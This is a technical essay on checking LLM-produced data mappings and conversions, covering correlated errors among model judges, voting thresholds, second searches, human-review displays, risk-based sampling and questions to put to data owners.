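A checking model may repeat the first model's mistakes even if it comes from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' errors on two large sets of multiple-choice results. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

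Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts a correlation *ρ* among *n* voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

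*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

The three judges' majority was right 93.3% of the time, only about a point better than their average.

Adding votes can help less when models estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in estimating quantities had a correlation of 0.59 across models and 0.91 within one model. By the same formula, 30 votes from different models are equivalent to 1.65 independent votes, and 30 votes from one model are equivalent to 1.1.

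A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select the correct answer.

None of these tests involved converting data, so the exact figures may not carry over. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) reports that many mixed groups did substantially better than repeated votes from one model, because other models can outvote one that is consistently wrong. But adding weaker models for variety can reduce accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading judges with five small open ones, which made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. Yet its majority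 was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading judges alone. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did best.

A program can also require more than a majority. Suppose the three independent voters above each accept 10% of wrong matches and reject 10% of right ones. If a match needs all three votes, only 0.1% of wrong matches get through, but the program rejects 27% of right ones. That may be a good trade for an adapter that nobody reviews. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses votes from 28 models to set such thresholds, and finds that shared errors can change which threshold is best.

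### Giving the second opinion different information

A second run is more useful if it searches differently from the first. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) used Claude Haiku 5.5 to match 3,162 columns in 41 tasks with two searches. One looked mainly in the target table that seemed to correspond to the source table, and the other looked in all tables. When the searches disagreed, which happened for 26% of columns, a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, chose between their candidates.

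| Method | Right first answer | Cost of all 41 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One assigned table | 75.7% | $5.79 |
| All tables | 83.1% | $6.15 |
| Both searches, chosen by stated confidence | 87.4% | $11.64 |
| Both searches, with a stronger judge for disagreements | 91.5% | $33.97 |

In one billing database, the wider search matched a customer's `home_currency` to a column of the same name in the wrong table. The narrower search matched that field correctly but missed `invoice_number`, whose counterpart was outside the assigned table. The judge chose correctly both times.

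Much of the gain came from the judge's strength, since Haiku 5.5 in the same role did no better than the confidence rule. Using two different searches also helped. On 19 tasks, at least one of the two was right for 88.8% of columns, compared with 80.3% for two runs of the wider search.

The judge does not check columns on which both searches agree, so it misses any mistake they share. Using the judge also costs more, but Kirlik and colleagues calculate that it is worth using if finding and repairing a wrong mapping costs more than about 25 cents. A wrong mapping that fills a whole database column will nearly always cost more than that to find and repair.

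Buss and colleagues vary the prompt by shuffling the columns, choosing different sample rows, and swapping the source and target, then combine the answers. This can expose a match that depends on column order, but it can't show which date 03/04/95 refers to, because none of the variations adds information about the supplier.

A model can also review finished matches. Korini and Bizer had a model check each match before adding it to a group, which raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.93 for Qwen. However, the reviewing model rejected more correct matches as groups grew. This was the main reason GPT-5.2's recall fell from 0.83 to 0.63 when the number of tables rose from 25 to 100.

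A reviewing model is least useful when it has the same information and tendencies as the model it checks. In tests by Kim and colleagues, judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The judge in the SilentGuard tests became useful only when it received extra counts from the server.

### What a human reviewer can see

A human reviewer may know facts that no model was given, such as that a supplier is British. Whether that knowledge helps depends on what the reviewer sees.

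A reviewer of a proposed mapping usually sees two field names and their descriptions. Parciak and colleagues noticed that their models tended to match two columns just because both held the time of an event, even if the events were clearly different. A hurried reviewer could make the same mistake. Showing the neighbouring columns and the second-best candidate would help, since `CHARTTIME` is much easier to interpret next to `STORETIME`.

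A list of proposed matches doesn't show which true matches are missing. GPT-4's 84 candidates were far quicker to check than all 1,839 possible pairs, but they left out about 11 of the 49 true matches. A second kind of prompt added 13 candidates for the reviewer to check but only one more true match.

In a converted record, a wind speed of 15.3 mph looks normal on its own. It looks wrong next to its source.

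| Field | Source | Target | What the reviewer can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 18.5 °C | 65.3 °F | Nothing wrong |
| Wind speed | 15.3 km/h | 15.3 mph | The unit changed but the number didn't |
| Time | 23 June, 14:30 UTC | 23 June, 12:30 UTC | The two times differ |

The display has to turn Unix seconds into a readable time, since few people would notice that 1782217800 is two hours early. It should also take its unit labels from the two systems' documentation, because labels supplied by the converting model may repeat its mistake.

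A missing conversion is hard to catch in code review because no line of code shows the error. Moonwell's reviewers approved a change that lacked a multiplication. Showing them the old and new code's results for the same input would have revealed a token's price falling from about $2,200 to $1.12.

### How well people catch plausible errors

Direct measurements of how many errors a checker accepts are hard to find. Parciak and colleagues counted the matches a person would have to check, but not the wrong ones that person would accept. The e-commerce tests by Zhang and colleagues offer indirect evidence. People accepted most of the answers from runs with a silently wrong value, though some of those answers may have been useful anyway.

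Moonwell is a single case, but the error there was large and the reviewers were checking code that controlled money. Together, these results give reason to doubt that a person's approval alone means much. They don't show how much better people would do if they could see the source, the units and earlier values.

### Plotting new values against old ones

A graph can show an error that is hard to see in a table of numbers. If a new adapter copies km/h figures into an mph field, the recorded wind speeds jump by a factor of 1.6 on the day it goes live. A single reading of 15.3 looks ordinary, but the jump is visible in a graph of a year's readings.

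For each proposed dark matter limit, Yuan and Ramanathan give their reviewers a graph that shows all the existing limits in grey and the new one in red, so a physicist can judge whether the new limit is plausible without reading the code. Labels in the proposal's title, such as "LOW CONFIDENCE" and "CONVENTION REVIEW", mark doubtful cases. The second label is probably more useful because it identifies what to check, whereas a model's stated confidence can be high even when it makes a common mistake.

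The graph makes errors of several powers of ten easy to see, but small ones can go unnoticed. For one experiment, the fixed pipeline traced the published curve correctly but left out a statistical adjustment that the experimenters apply to their limit. Its values typically differed from theirs by about 7%, which is hard to see on axes that cover many powers of ten. The agent made the adjustment and came within about 1%.

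### Choosing which records to check

A random sample is good for estimating how common errors are, but it can miss a rare type of record. Suppose a laboratory file has 9,900 glucose results and 100 cholesterol results, and the adapter uses the glucose conversion factor for both. A random sample of 50 results has about a 60% chance of containing no cholesterol results. Checking one result for each substance, two in total, finds the error.

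A reviewer who samples by risk might start with whatever could change the conversion, checking one record for every unit, currency, substance and supplier, and several from each side of a clock change. The reviewer would next check records on which two methods disagree and those where an error would do the most harm, such as large payments and drug doses. A smaller random sample is still worth taking because it can reveal problems that nobody thought to list.

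A reviewer needs to sample the output continuously when the model converts records directly. If the model generates an adapter instead, the reviewer can concentrate on the first records, then check again whenever the code, schema or source changes.

### Asking the system's owner

Reviewers who lack the fact needed to resolve an ambiguity cannot resolve it, however carefully they check. In that case, the model should ask someone who has the fact, usually the person responsible for the source system.

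Asking is worthwhile if two readings fit all the available evidence but lead to different results, and a wrong guess would cost more than asking. Suppose 95% of suppliers put the day first, and one supplier's file has 10,000 ambiguous dates that would each cost $1 to correct. Guessing that the day comes first has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10,000 × $1 = $500, while asking takes one email. For a single date, the expected cost is five cents, so marking it as uncertain may be enough.

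AgentAbstain found that agents often go ahead when they should stop, so ordinary code should ask a person for clarification where it can. A program can detect that a date is valid as both day/month and month/day, or that an amount has no currency, and hold the record until somebody answers.

The wording of the question also matters. If asked "Is the date format standard?", an owner will probably say yes, whichever format it is. It is better to cite a real record and ask which of the two readings is correct.

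| Ambiguity | Question that settles it |
|---|---|
| 03/04/95 | Did order 1182 arrive on 3 April or 4 March? |
| Stock of 40 | Is this 40 pens or 40 boxes, and how many pens are in a box? |
| 660,600 employees | Does this include temporary staff and subsidiaries, and is it an average or a year-end count? |
| Sensor reading of 0 | Does the sensor ever write 0 when it has no reading? |
| No department for Ron | Is the department unknown, or does he not have one? |

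Two follow-up questions apply to almost any field. The first is whether the answer holds for every row and year, since one column can mix conventions, as Primark's employee figures did. The second is whether the owner can supply a record whose correct converted value is already known, like the reference point the Laufenburg planners needed.

Owners can be mistaken, so a program should test the owner's answer against the data. If the owner says that dates start with the day but the file contains 12/31/95, somebody has to explain that row. Once the answer is confirmed, the adapter's developer should store it as a declaration, with the owner's name and the date.

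### When review becomes a formality

The strongest argument for human review is that a person can bring in facts from outside the data and doesn't share a model's training. The main objection is volume. At ten seconds each, checking 10,000 records takes about 28 hours, so a company that converts that many every day would need about four full-time reviewers. If nearly every record is right, the reviewers will also have little reason to keep looking carefully, and they may start approving records out of habit.

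This objection is convincing for direct conversion, where every record is a new chance for error, but much weaker for mappings and generated adapters. Reviewing each of OMOP's 432 columns for five minutes takes 36 hours, and those decisions then apply to every record. A company with limited review time should therefore use most of it before the adapter goes live.

A company can also measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. It can add 20 records with known errors, such as unconverted wind speeds and swapped dates, to the review queue and remove them afterwards. If reviewers find 12 of the 20, and real errors are about as easy to spot, checking every record would reduce an error rate of 1% to about 0.4%. If they find only two, the error rate would still be about 0.9%.
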